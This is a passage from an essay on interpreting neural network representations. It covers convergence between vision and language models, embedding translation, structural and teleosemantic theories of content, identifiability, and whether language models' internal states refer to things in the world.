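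Koepke and colleagues questioned whether shared neighbourhoods show detailed agreement between models. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, so two models can agree simply because there are few alternatives. When they increased the number of items to 15 million, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model's nearest neighbour might now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language also held up when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

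One explanation is that captions leave out visual detail. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer captions, but agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at about 100 to 250 words. It reached 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that ranks all the distances between items, and 83% to 92% on CKA, which depends mostly on the broad layout. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the finer detail differently.

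In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that when Gröger and colleagues compared local neighbours with global distances, they changed both the scale of the comparison and whether distances counted. They built a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. It links all the items into a single tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also increased with model capability after the correction, but the increase faded as they required link lengths to match more closely.

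In the newest analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their data these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. The tree therefore adds little to a count of nearest neighbours. They also found that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a trend by itself. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers fixed in advance, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend.

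Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence on the overall layout remains an open question. Their results also give reason for caution about neighbour overlap. In another model family, at a fixed layer, neighbour overlap's correlation with model size was 0.84 when they clipped extreme activation values, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −0.92 when they didn't.

An interpreter can infer from this that an image model and a language model probably both separate cars from dogs, but she should be more careful with finer distinctions. The scores are averages over a whole collection, so they can't show whether two models share the particular concept behind her label.

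### Translation without paired examples

If two models arrange texts similarly enough, it should be possible to match their states by the arrangement alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained a translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another, so it never received the same text in both forms. The translator converts each embedding into a shared space and then into the other model's space. Its training favoured translations with four properties:

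1. A network trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones fails to do so.
2. Converting an embedding into the shared space and back to its own space recovers the original.
3. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back also recovers the original.
4. Pairs of texts are about as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 of the target model's own embeddings belonged to the same passage. They tried 20 combinations of source and target model. In 14 of them, the nearest embedding was practically never the right one without translation, but it was right 82% to 100% of the time with translation. The other six combinations involved three models with the same underlying design, and there the nearest embedding was right at least 99% of the time even without translation. The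 average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

These results are impressive, but training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. The translators, which had learned from search questions and Wikipedia answers, did much worse on some other material. On medical records, one translator found the right text only 1% of the time. The main tests compared text models with each other, so they support convergence among text models better than they support Huh and colleagues' claim about images and text.

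An interpreter can use the method to label the states of an unfamiliar model. Jha and colleagues translated the unfamiliar model's embeddings into the space of a second model, which they could query, and looked for the nearest topic label there. The label therefore depends on how the second model groups topics as well as on the translation.

### New words for a model's concepts

Sometimes the interpreter has no suitable word. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes work from 2025 with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim in which they taught models new words. They collected examples of a kind of answer, added a made-up word to the model's vocabulary, and trained only the numbers that represent this word until requests using it produced answers like the examples. They then asked the model what the word meant and tested its description by using it in place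 of the word.

In one case the examples were terse, single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms of the new word, a small model called Gemma-3-4B offered "lack", which Hewitt at first took for a failure. But when the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe as "a lack answer", the model replied with a few clipped words. This reply was closer in tone to the examples than the one it gave when they asked for a single sentence. "Lack" had a similar effect, to some extent, on the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

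Hewitt calls such words machine-only synonyms. They show that an interpreter can misunderstand a model even when it answers in ordinary English, since few English speakers would guess the state that "lack" goes with. The substitution test is useful here because it doesn't depend on whether the description sounds right. But it checks only the effect on the model's answers, and the researchers chose the examples themselves. People can already describe a terse, one-sentence answer, so the example doesn't show that the method would reveal a concept people don't have. Hewitt says nobody has yet worked out the conditions under which models can describe what they have learned.

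### When a word has no counterpart

A new word helps when the model has a concept that the interpreter lacks. The reverse problem arises when she has a word that corresponds to nothing in the model. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a version of this in which an agent's goal refers to the states of its current model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

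Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. Suppose an engineer of that period could give a machine the goal of keeping as much caloric as possible in a boiler, and the machine then learned modern physics. When hot and cold water mix, "caloric" translates well enough as thermal energy. But friction can produce thermal energy for as long as someone keeps rubbing, and caloric was supposed to be impossible to create. No quantity in the machine's new model has all the properties that caloric was supposed to have.

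For models with a finite number of states, de Blanc suggested looking for a mapping between the old states and the new ones that preserves the effects of actions as well as possible. Acting and then translating the result should give about the same answer as translating first and then acting. Such a mapping can carry a goal over to the new model, but even the best available mapping may be a bad one.

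In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth raises a related difficulty about human values. People mostly care about latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, someone who wants her friend to be happy doesn't just want him to look happy whenever she sees him. An AI meant to act on her wishes therefore has to find what her variable corresponds to in its own model or in the world. If she wants the spirits of her ancestors to be at peace, her variable may not correspond to anything in either.

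An interpreter may not notice that a model lacks one of her concepts. If she believed in caloric, she could train a probe for it on a modern physics model, and the probe would do well on examples of mixing water, because the model's representation of thermal energy would give the right answers. She would discover the problem only by testing cases such as friction, where her concept and the model's lead to different predictions. The natural latent theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both parties expect the same observations, and believers in caloric and modern physicists don't.

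### Agreement and accuracy

If an interpreter finds after these checks that her concept matches the model's, she may take the match as evidence that both are right. Two witnesses who tell the same story are more believable than one if they haven't spoken to each other. Huh and colleagues reason similarly when they attribute convergence to the single reality behind images and text.

The comparison with witnesses depends on the witnesses being independent. Language models learn from many of the same web pages, and Koepke and colleagues note that we would expect image and text models to share broad categories because their internet data overlaps. If a popular encyclopaedia gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, two models trained on it may have matching internal states for the date and give the same wrong answer. The natural latent theorem also applies to these models, because it requires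 the two agents to make the same predictions, whether or not they are true.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) adds that similar arrangements of states in two models don't establish what the states represent. A state that is active for both rain and lawn sprinklers might mean "rain" or "rain or sprinkler", and finding a matching state in a second model doesn't show which.

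## Whether shared structure fixes what is represented

A researcher could compare one model's states with the world instead of with another model's states. According to structural theories of content, an internal model represents whatever has the same structure, meaning that the relations among its states match the relations among the things they stand for. These theories are proposals about the second relation, *R*.

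### The case for structure

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap describes a railway map that shows which stations have a line between them, but gives no names and distorts the distances. Someone who knew the network could still work out which station each dot represents, for example by looking for the station where the most lines meet. If two stations tied, she could compare their neighbours, and then their neighbours' neighbours. Rapaport cites the map to show that we can describe any object in a domain through its relations to the others, without linking it to anything outside the domain.

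Structure also explains why an internal model is useful. Johnson-Laird's layout put the fork to the left of the cup, a relation that was not in the description but holds for any table with the same arrangement.

Robert Cummins, in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), holds that a representation's content depends on its structure, but he distinguishes the content from the target, which is the thing the system applies the representation to. If a tourist uses an accurate map of Leeds to get around Bradford, the map's content is Leeds but its target is Bradford. Without targets, a structural theory has trouble explaining error. A map of Leeds with one street missing would perfectly match a slightly different city, and nothing in its structure makes it a bad map of Leeds rather than a good map of that other city.

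Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, in *Notes toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation* (2004), stress that the states need not share any properties with what they represent. A thermometer, for example, represents temperature by the height of its mercury, which increases with temperature. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), adds that the system must exploit the correspondence. His main example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent locations tend to excite each other. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves. If these models are right, the match between connections and adjacency helps explain why the rat reaches its food.

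### Four cities

Suppose that four cities stand at the corners of a square with sides of 100 km.

```
A   B
D   C
```

A system stores four points, numbered 1 to 4, and the distances between them. The distances 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 are 100, and the distances 1–3 and 2–4 are 141. There are 24 ways to assign the four points to the four cities. To preserve the distances, point 1 can go to any of the four cities, point 3 must go to the opposite corner, and point 2 can go to either of the two cities left. So 4 × 2 = 8 assignments fit equally well. These are the ways of rotating or flipping the square.

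If something outside the system ties point 1 to city A, two assignments remain. Also tying point 2 to the neighbouring city B leaves only one. Tying point 3 to C instead would still leave two, because the distances already put point 3 at C once point 1 is at A.

The ambiguity so far comes from the symmetry of the square. If all six distances were different, as they would be for most real cities, only one assignment would fit the structure. But this assumes that the stored numbers stand for distances, which the structure doesn't establish.

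One assignment takes 1 to A, 2 to C, 3 to B and 4 to D. The pairs that the system stores as 100 apart are then A–C, C–B, B–D and D–A. Not all of these pairs are 100 km apart, but they are exactly the pairs of cities at different latitudes. If "100" stands for "at different latitudes" and "141" for "at the same latitude", this assignment and seven others fit perfectly. If "100" stands for "at different longitudes" and "141" for "at the same longitude", the remaining eight fit. Each of the 24 assignments therefore fits some relation among the cities.

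| Links from outside | Assignments left if the numbers stand for distances | Assignments left if any relation may count |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 24 |
| 1 is A | 2 | 6 |
| 1 is A, 3 is C | 2 | 2 |
| 1 is A, 2 is B | 1 | 2 |

In this example, familiar relations happen to cover every assignment. In other cases they may not, but a logician can always define a relation that does by listing the pairs it holds between. A system that stores the distances between 1,000 cities on an irregular map needs no outside links if we know that the numbers stand for distances, but it needs 999 links if they may stand for any relation.

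### Newman and Putnam

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman objected in a review the following year that this is almost no knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains that if we know only that *some* relation among a set of things has a certain structure, we know only how many things there are, because any collection of the right size has such a relation. For example, any four objects have some relation with the pattern stored in the four-city system.

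William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman later applied the objection to scientific theories. Suppose someone replaces a theory's terms for unobservable things with "there are some things and relations such that...". The resulting statement is true if the theory is consistent, its observable consequences are true and the world contains enough things. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) points out that it is therefore a mistake to report Newman as showing that the statement is only about how many things exist, since it also requires the theory to fit what we observe.

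Defenders of structural knowledge say that Newman's objection attacks a weaker claim than the one Russell needs. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes knowing that some relation or other has a structure from knowing the structure of the relations between objects without knowing which object is which. Only the weaker claim is trivial. In the four-city case, the weaker claim allows all 24 assignments, while knowing the pattern of distances leaves eight. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also argues that structural knowledge is informative and may be the most we can hope for. Learning that four cities form a square is informative, but it doesn't tell an interpreter whether a state is about city A or city B.

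Hilary Putnam extended the problem to every word in a language. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries, yet the sentence stays true in exactly the same circumstances. He shuffles the objects that words refer to, then adjusts every predicate to match. Suppose that "1 is a port" is true because point 1 stands for A, and A is a port. If we reassign point 1 to B, we can also reassign "is a port" to the cities that replace the ports in the shuffle. These include B, so the sentence is still true. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, so even a complete list of true sentences doesn't determine what any word refers to. For a similar reason, an unrestricted alignment map lets almost any algorithm fit a network.

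The obvious answer is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use it. Putnam replies that "cause" is just another word, so a shuffle can reinterpret that too. Lewis answers in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal connection only has to exist, and doesn't depend on a sentence about causes to fix what "cat" refers to. This seems right, because an engineer can connect a camera to a system that has no word for "camera".

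### Restricting the relations

Lewis's solution is that reference favours natural properties and relations, such as being made of copper, over arbitrary lists. Carnap had tried something similar in 1928, when he limited his descriptions to "founded" relations, which correspond to something we can experience. Restrictions like these rule out relations defined only by listing pairs, but they help much less with the four cities, because being at different latitudes seems about as natural as being 100 km apart.

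Requiring the relations to be natural may also exclude too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos objects that theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. For example, a warehouse system might usefully represent which shelves are due for restocking, even though that depends on company policy rather than on a natural relation.

Shea's requirement handles the latitudes better. Suppose the four-city system plans delivery rounds and buys fuel for them, adding up the stored numbers along each possible route and choosing the smallest total. Because the numbers match distances, its vans don't run out of fuel. The numbers' match with differences in latitude doesn't help explain this success. The requirement therefore eliminates 16 of the 24 assignments without any appeal to naturalness.

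The other eight remain if the system only has to buy fuel, because a round trip in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 is 400 km under all of them. If the system also sends a van to collect a parcel from point 1, the van has to reach the city where the parcel is, so success depends on which city point 1 stands for. Use can therefore settle which city a point stands for, but only through the system's connections to particular places.

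A few such connections can do much to fix what the points represent, as the table shows. But structure can't supply the first one. If a dispatcher types "A" next to point 1, that connects the point to the city only if the letter already stands for the city. If the van always goes to A when the system selects point 1, the point is physically connected to the city, but also to the van's engine. A theory of content has to explain why the point stands for the city and not for the engine.

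### Language models without eyes or hands

A system that handles only text has no direct contact with the things the text describes. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people. The octopus can produce sensible replies about coconuts, but Bender and Koller argue that it has no way of connecting the word to actual coconuts.

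Anders Søgaard replied in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) that text alone is probably enough to learn what words refer to. People's use of language reflects the world they live in, so patterns in how words occur together are fairly stable across languages and resemble patterns in other sources, such as images. On this view, the relations among a language model's states already nearly match the relations among things in the world, and we can find out what the states refer to by aligning the two.

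Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models gave similar activations to terms for similar colours, although the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found directions in language models' activations that put places and events roughly in their real spatial and temporal order. But Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that the statistics of colour words also have a structure similar to that of colours. A model might use a match between its states and these statistics, in which case the match with colours is a side effect.

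One of two tests that Williams proposes, following Shea, is whether later processing is sensitive to the relations among the states, and not just to each state separately. If a person's neurons differed in colour, their shades might happen to match some pattern in her surroundings, but no process in her brain would respond to the differences in shade. Language models seem to respond to some relations among their activations. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model answered "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland because certain layers added a particular vector to its activation. When they added this vector while the model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

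Williams's other test is whether the model's success depends on how well its states match the world. To apply it, a researcher has to decide what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" now fails if its task is to give the right capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

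Williams settles this by looking at the model's training. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Many models then receive further training based on human ratings for qualities such as honesty, and he thinks this can give them the task of answering truthfully. But raters can reward only what they believe is true. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, this training will favour "Sydney". Success in this training therefore depends on the facts only to the extent that raters know or check them.

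A model that only predicts text could still represent real capitals as a step towards its predictions. Williams suggests testing this by rearranging the model's activations, once to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and once to match the pairs of words that occur together most often. The two sets of pairs differ, because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the model uses the real pairs, the first change should improve its performance more than the second.

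The closest existing experiment, by Yida Chen and colleagues in 2023, moved activations for city names towards or away from the cities' real coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only a little. But the models had not been trained on human ratings, so Williams argues that the experimenters should have measured success by how well the models predicted text. The experiment also did not compare real locations with word statistics. Williams concludes that text-only models might represent the world, but that nobody has yet shown that any particular state does so. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it gives Søgaard less than he wants, because shared structure is only the starting point for Williams's tests.

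### What data determine

Statisticians have a more exact version of this problem, called identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough data would determine its hidden variables, perhaps apart from some harmless changes. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability for neural networks. A network's representations are *statistically* identifiable if training it again would produce the same ones. They are *structurally* identifiable if they match the real variables that produced the data. Statistical identifiability doesn't imply structural, because a network could learn the same wrong variables every time.

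Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate a positive theorem from earlier work. It covers models, including most language models, that calculate the probability of an output *y* for an input *x* as

*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over every possible output *y*′. In a language model, *f*(*x*) is the final activation and *g*(*y*) is a list of numbers for the token *y*. The theorem makes three assumptions about two such models:

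1. They have the same possible outputs, and their lists have the same length.
2. In at least one model, the differences between activations cover every direction in the space, and so do the differences between the output lists. This requires more outputs than there are numbers in a list.
3. They give every output the same probability for every input.

If these conditions hold, there is an invertible matrix *A* such that *f*(*x*) = *A f*′(*x*) for every input, where *f*′ is the second model's version of *f*. Anyone who knows *A* can convert either model's final activations into the other's.

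But the data can't determine *A*. Suppose a small model chooses between three words, and its activation for a text is (2, 1), where the first number measures rain and the second measures wind. A second model has the same activations, rotated so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (0.6*a* − 0.8*b*, 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*).

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| activation for the text | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| list for "umbrella" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
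| list for "kite" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| list for "the" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| scores for the three words | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

The two models give the same probabilities for any text. In the second model, though, each number is a mixture of rain and wind, so a researcher who labels the first number "rain" will be wrong.

The matrix can also stretch the space. If an engineer doubles the first number in every activation and halves it in every output list, the scores don't change, but four activations that formed a square now form a rectangle. A structural theory that relies on the distances between activations would then give different contents to two models that behave identically. Shea's version can avoid this problem by counting only the relations that later processing uses. Here the output lists compensate for the stretching, so the changed distances don't affect the scores.

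Researchers can remove some of this freedom with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the variables are statistically independent. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this method leaves only the order and signs of the variables undetermined. Two variables have two possible orders and four combinations of signs, which gives eight possibilities. These are the same eight as for the square, because each combination of swapping and reversing the axes rotates the square or flips it over. Nelson and colleagues say there is generally no reasonable way to choose the signs, because a position could equally well run from left to right or from right to left. The mirrored camera is an example of this ambiguity.

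Nelson and colleagues have to make assumptions about the world to show that the variables are also the real ones. Roughly, the process that turns the real variables into data must not distort distances much, and the network must be able to reconstruct the data perfectly. Their method did well on artificial images, where researchers know the real variables. On microscope images of cells, it helped separate biological differences from differences between batches of experiments. This is useful evidence that such methods can find real variables, but researchers have to know what the batches were before they can say that a variable tracks them.

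### Similar answers from different states

The theorem requires the two models to give *exactly* the same probabilities, which separately trained models almost never do. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities aren't enough. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, can be as small as we like even when no matrix relates their activations.

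The construction rearranges one model's output lists, moves its activations to match, and then makes the output lists in both models longer. As the length increases, both models assign almost all their probability to the same answer. Their probabilities for the unlikely answers still differ, but this hardly affects the divergence. When the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity, which would be 1 if a matrix related the activations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

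Nielsen and colleagues found a milder case in networks trained to classify small photographs. Two training runs gave nearly equal losses on new images, 1.19 and 1.18, but one network placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The linear similarity between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well, but their outputs were not nearly identical. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may be less severe in large models.

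A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), compares the models' scores before they become probabilities. This measure gives full weight to disagreements about unlikely outputs, and the paper proves that models with close enough scores must have activations that are nearly linearly related. KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no output's probability falls below some minimum, and even then the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful.

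This matters for distillation, in which engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". In one of the paper's experiments, the teacher recognised 33 kinds of bird, and a linear probe could read attributes such as crest colour from its activations. Students trained to minimise KL divergence identified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but probes for the attributes did only slightly better than chance. Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept much more of this information. So an interpreter can't assume that her labels for a model still apply to a distilled copy, even if the copy gives the same answers.

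## Choosing what ties an internal state to the thing it represents

The delivery system's point 1 is physically connected to both the van's engine and city A, so an interpreter needs a reason to say that it represents one and not the other. Theories differ on whether that reason should come from what makes a state occur, how the system came to have it, or what the system does with it. The choice of theory affects what evidence the interpreter needs. For a language model, it can also change her answer about what a state represents from "rain" to "the word 'rain'".

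### A feature that fires on weather reports

Fred Dretske began from the way smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives his strict definition, on which a state carries the information that something is true only if, under suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable. On either definition, the interpreter needs to find a correlation between the state and the world, which she can look for with probes.

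Suppose a network reads daily reports from a town where it rains on 20% of days. The word "rain" appears in 60% of the reports on wet days and 10% of those on dry days. One feature fires on 90% of the reports that contain the word, whatever the weather, and on no others. In 1,000 reports, the numbers are as follows.

| | Wet days | Dry days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all reports | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
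| reports with the word "rain" | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| reports on which the feature fires | 108 | 72 | 180 |

When the feature fires, the probability of rain is 108/180, or 0.6, compared with 0.2 before. On the weaker definition, then, the feature carries information about rain. But the probability of rain given the word alone is 120/200, which is also 0.6:

*P*(rain | word, firing) = *P*(rain | word) = 0.6.

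Someone who has already seen the word learns nothing more about the weather from the feature. On the strict definition, the feature carries the information that the report contains the word, because it fires only when the word is present, but it does not carry the information that it rained.

The feature could still represent something beyond the word. If we knew exactly what light was reaching a woman's eyes, we would learn nothing more from her brain activity about whether a cat was in front of her, yet most people would still say that her brain represents the cat. This problem of near and distant causes arises for any system that learns about distant things through nearer ones. Landau and Keren mention reflected light and the image on the retina as steps between a dog and the brain state it causes, and a brain state that correlates with the dog usually correlates with those steps too.

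One response is to look for a distant cause that many different near causes share. A second feature might fire for "rain", for the Spanish *llueve* and for a description of guests with dripping umbrellas. No single word explains this pattern, so rain is a better candidate than any word for what the feature represents. But "text that suggests rain" also fits every case, including the reports that were wrong.

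Another difficulty with the strict definition is that someone has to choose the background conditions. If the interpreter counts only days on which the reporters made no mistakes, and "rain" then appears only on wet days, rain is certain given the feature, but it isn't if she counts every day. She needs a reason for choosing which days to count, and she can't get it from the correlations.

### Cats, foxes and error

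Correlation also makes mistakes hard to explain. Suppose a security camera's software has a state that cats usually trigger, but one night a fox triggers it. If the state means whatever triggers it, it means "cat or fox", so it was correct about the fox. The same reasoning would turn any mistake into a correct report of something broader, so no state could misrepresent anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because "cat or fox" is a disjunction.

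Dretske answered that a state's content depends on the information it carried while the system was learning. If only cats triggered the state during that period, it means "cat", and if a fox triggers it later, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox would have triggered the state during learning too, if one had walked past, and that no clear line separates learning from use. The second objection is weaker for a neural network, since engineers often fix the weights when training ends. But a network's training data usually contain errors. If the 1,000 weather reports were the training set, the feature fired on 72 dry days while the network was still learning.

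Dretske's proposal gives sensible results for the mirrored camera, because it makes the accuracy of the stored positions depend on whether the system learned before or after the engineer fitted the mirror.

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causes depend on which. In the case of the cat state, he would reason as follows.

1. Cats trigger the state, and so do some foxes at night.
2. If cats didn't trigger it, foxes wouldn't either, because foxes trigger it only by looking like cats.
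3. If foxes stopped triggering it, cats still would.
4. The connection with foxes therefore depends on the connection with cats, but not the other way round, so the state means "cat".

Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. To apply it, the interpreter has to find out what would happen if one of the connections didn't exist. She could retrain the network to ignore foxes and check that cats still trigger the state, but she could probably also retrain it to ignore cats and still respond to foxes. Fodor's test depends on what would happen with the smallest possible change to the actual network, and it isn't obvious which retraining counts as the smallest.

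The test gives a clearer result for the first rain feature, which the weather can affect only through the word "rain". If an engineer stops the feature from responding to the word, actual rain can no longer trigger it. But the word still triggers it when she gives the network only fiction, which has no connection with the local weather. The feature's connection with the weather therefore depends on its connection with the word, so the feature means the word.

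The same argument might also show that the cat state means "cat-like appearance", since cats affect a camera only through how they look. Fodor replied that cats have countless appearances and would still trigger the state if any one of these stopped triggering it. This reply also applies to the second rain feature, which would still respond to rain if it lost its connection with *llueve*. So Fodor's theory treats the two features differently, which seems right. But he has to deny that all the cat-like appearances together count as a single cause, and a similar denial is harder to defend for a network that receives only text.

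### What the frog's eye is for

A frog's eye has cells that fire when a small dark thing moves past, and the frog then strikes with its tongue. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, describes how frogs that struck at shadows or airgun pellets went hungry, while those that tracked flies survived and reproduced. According to teleosemantics, the firing represents whatever the cells have the function of detecting, and that function depends on why earlier frogs with such cells survived.

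This is a good answer to the disjunction problem because a function doesn't depend on how often something performs it. If a scientist fires pellets past a frog all day, most of the frog's strikes will be at pellets, but its cells don't acquire the function of detecting pellets.

The history is less helpful for choosing between near and distant causes. The flies that passed the frog's ancestors were both food and small dark moving things. Ruth Millikan thinks the signal's meaning depends on what uses it. The tongue's strike helps the frog only if it catches food, so the signal means something like "food there", and striking at a pellet is a mistake. Karen Neander thinks the meaning depends on what the cells have the function of responding to, which is a small dark moving thing. The signal is then accurate when a pellet passes, even though the frog gets nothing to eat. Both appeal to the same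 evolutionary history, so an interpreter who knew a network's full training history would still have to choose between their views.

Abram Demski, who criticised the semantics box, has defended a simple version of teleosemantics, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. This view has the advantage of explaining why representation goes in only one direction even though correlation goes in both. The feature's firing triples the probability of rain, from 0.2 to 0.6, and rain triples the probability of firing, from 0.18 to 0.54, but nobody thinks that rain represents the feature. Demski can say that training adjusted the feature to fit something else, while nothing adjusted the weather to fit the feature.

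One reader objected that this leads to a regress. To find out what "thermodynamics" refers to, we might have to examine the people who shaped the concept and their goals, but those goals have contents that we would also have to explain. Another reader replied that some optimisation doesn't need a mind, since natural selection shaped the frog's eye without any concept of flies.

That reply stops the regress for frogs. The algorithm that trains a language model has no mind either, but it fits the model to text people wrote and answers people preferred. Cojocariu thinks this undermines the comparison with frogs, because the frog's ancestors dealt with flies themselves, while the model gets its connection to the world from human raters. But selection by people can produce functions that concern the world. If a breeder keeps only the dogs that find truffles, the dogs' states can come to represent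 truffles. Cojocariu's objection is stronger when it comes to contact with the world, because the dogs smell the truffles, whereas a text-only model encounters only words.

### Swampman and the accidental network

In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate walks and talks as the man does, but it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. A theory that bases content entirely on history implies that Swampman's states have no content, even when he appears to ask for a glass of water.

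Landau and Keren discuss Nicholas Shea's response that Swampman would have no settled contents at first but would begin to acquire them as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. Shea's theory can apply to neural networks because he allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution.

A neural network could in principle be like Swampman. Suppose an engineer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained language model. The two models would give the same answers, but only the trained one has a history of selection. Shea's response helps less here than with Swampman, because a model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from its conversations. Perhaps the accidental model would gain functions if a company kept using it because its answers were good.

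Historical theories therefore imply that an interpreter can't work out what a model's states represent from its weights and activations alone. She also needs to know how the model was trained, and developers often don't publish the details. This is awkward in practice, but it isn't a decisive objection, since two identical copies of the camera system could already represent different boxes.

### What training selects for

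Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply these ideas to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They extend Harnad's question about symbols to the vectors inside a language model, asking whether anything in them is about rain or only about patterns in text. They answer that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so.

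They think language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the training text. The second is harder to meet, because a model's immediate function is only to predict the next token. In the rain example, a feature that fires on "rain" may help predict "umbrella". It can help just as much on the 72 dry days as on the 108 wet ones, because the network predicts the report, not the weather. The feature's usefulness for prediction therefore gives an interpreter no reason to think it means "it is raining" rather than "this report mentions rain".

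Like Williams, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training on human feedback can change this. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank a language model's answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such models acquire the function of producing true statements because the rankings usually take account of truthfulness. A model can have this function without being reliable, just as a prey animal's alarm state can represent predators even if harmless noises often trigger it.

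For the rain feature, this depends on whether the raters check the model's answers against a rain gauge or only against the report. Even raters with a gauge can't let the model observe the weather directly, and can only train it to rely less on reports that look unreliable. Feedback changes what counts as a good answer, but it may do little to improve the model's information about the weather.

A version of the choice between near and distant causes also arises here. The states that survive this training tend to produce answers that are true, that raters like and that the reward model scores highly. If these three properties always occurred together, we could not tell from the training history which one the states had the function of producing, just as we can't tell from the frog's history whether its cells detect food or small dark things.

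In a 2026 blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière still treat feedback as their most straightforward case. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in tightly constrained subjects such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move.

Their theory implies that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. CLIP, a network from 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that its success depended only on pairing each picture with its own caption, so this training didn't give it the function of representing what the pictures show. They say much the same about SayCan, a robot that used a language model to break instructions into steps, because the robot's successes and failures never altered the language model. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are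 better candidates for representing the world. Their developers train them on images, body positions and movements together, so the training can favour states that help the robot act successfully.

The claim about CLIP is open to question. People mostly write captions that describe their pictures, so a network can hardly match the pairs without picking up what the pictures show. A defender of the claim has to reply that this makes dogs a *cause* of CLIP's success but not part of what it was trained to get right. Anyone who accepts that reply should say the same about most next-token prediction.

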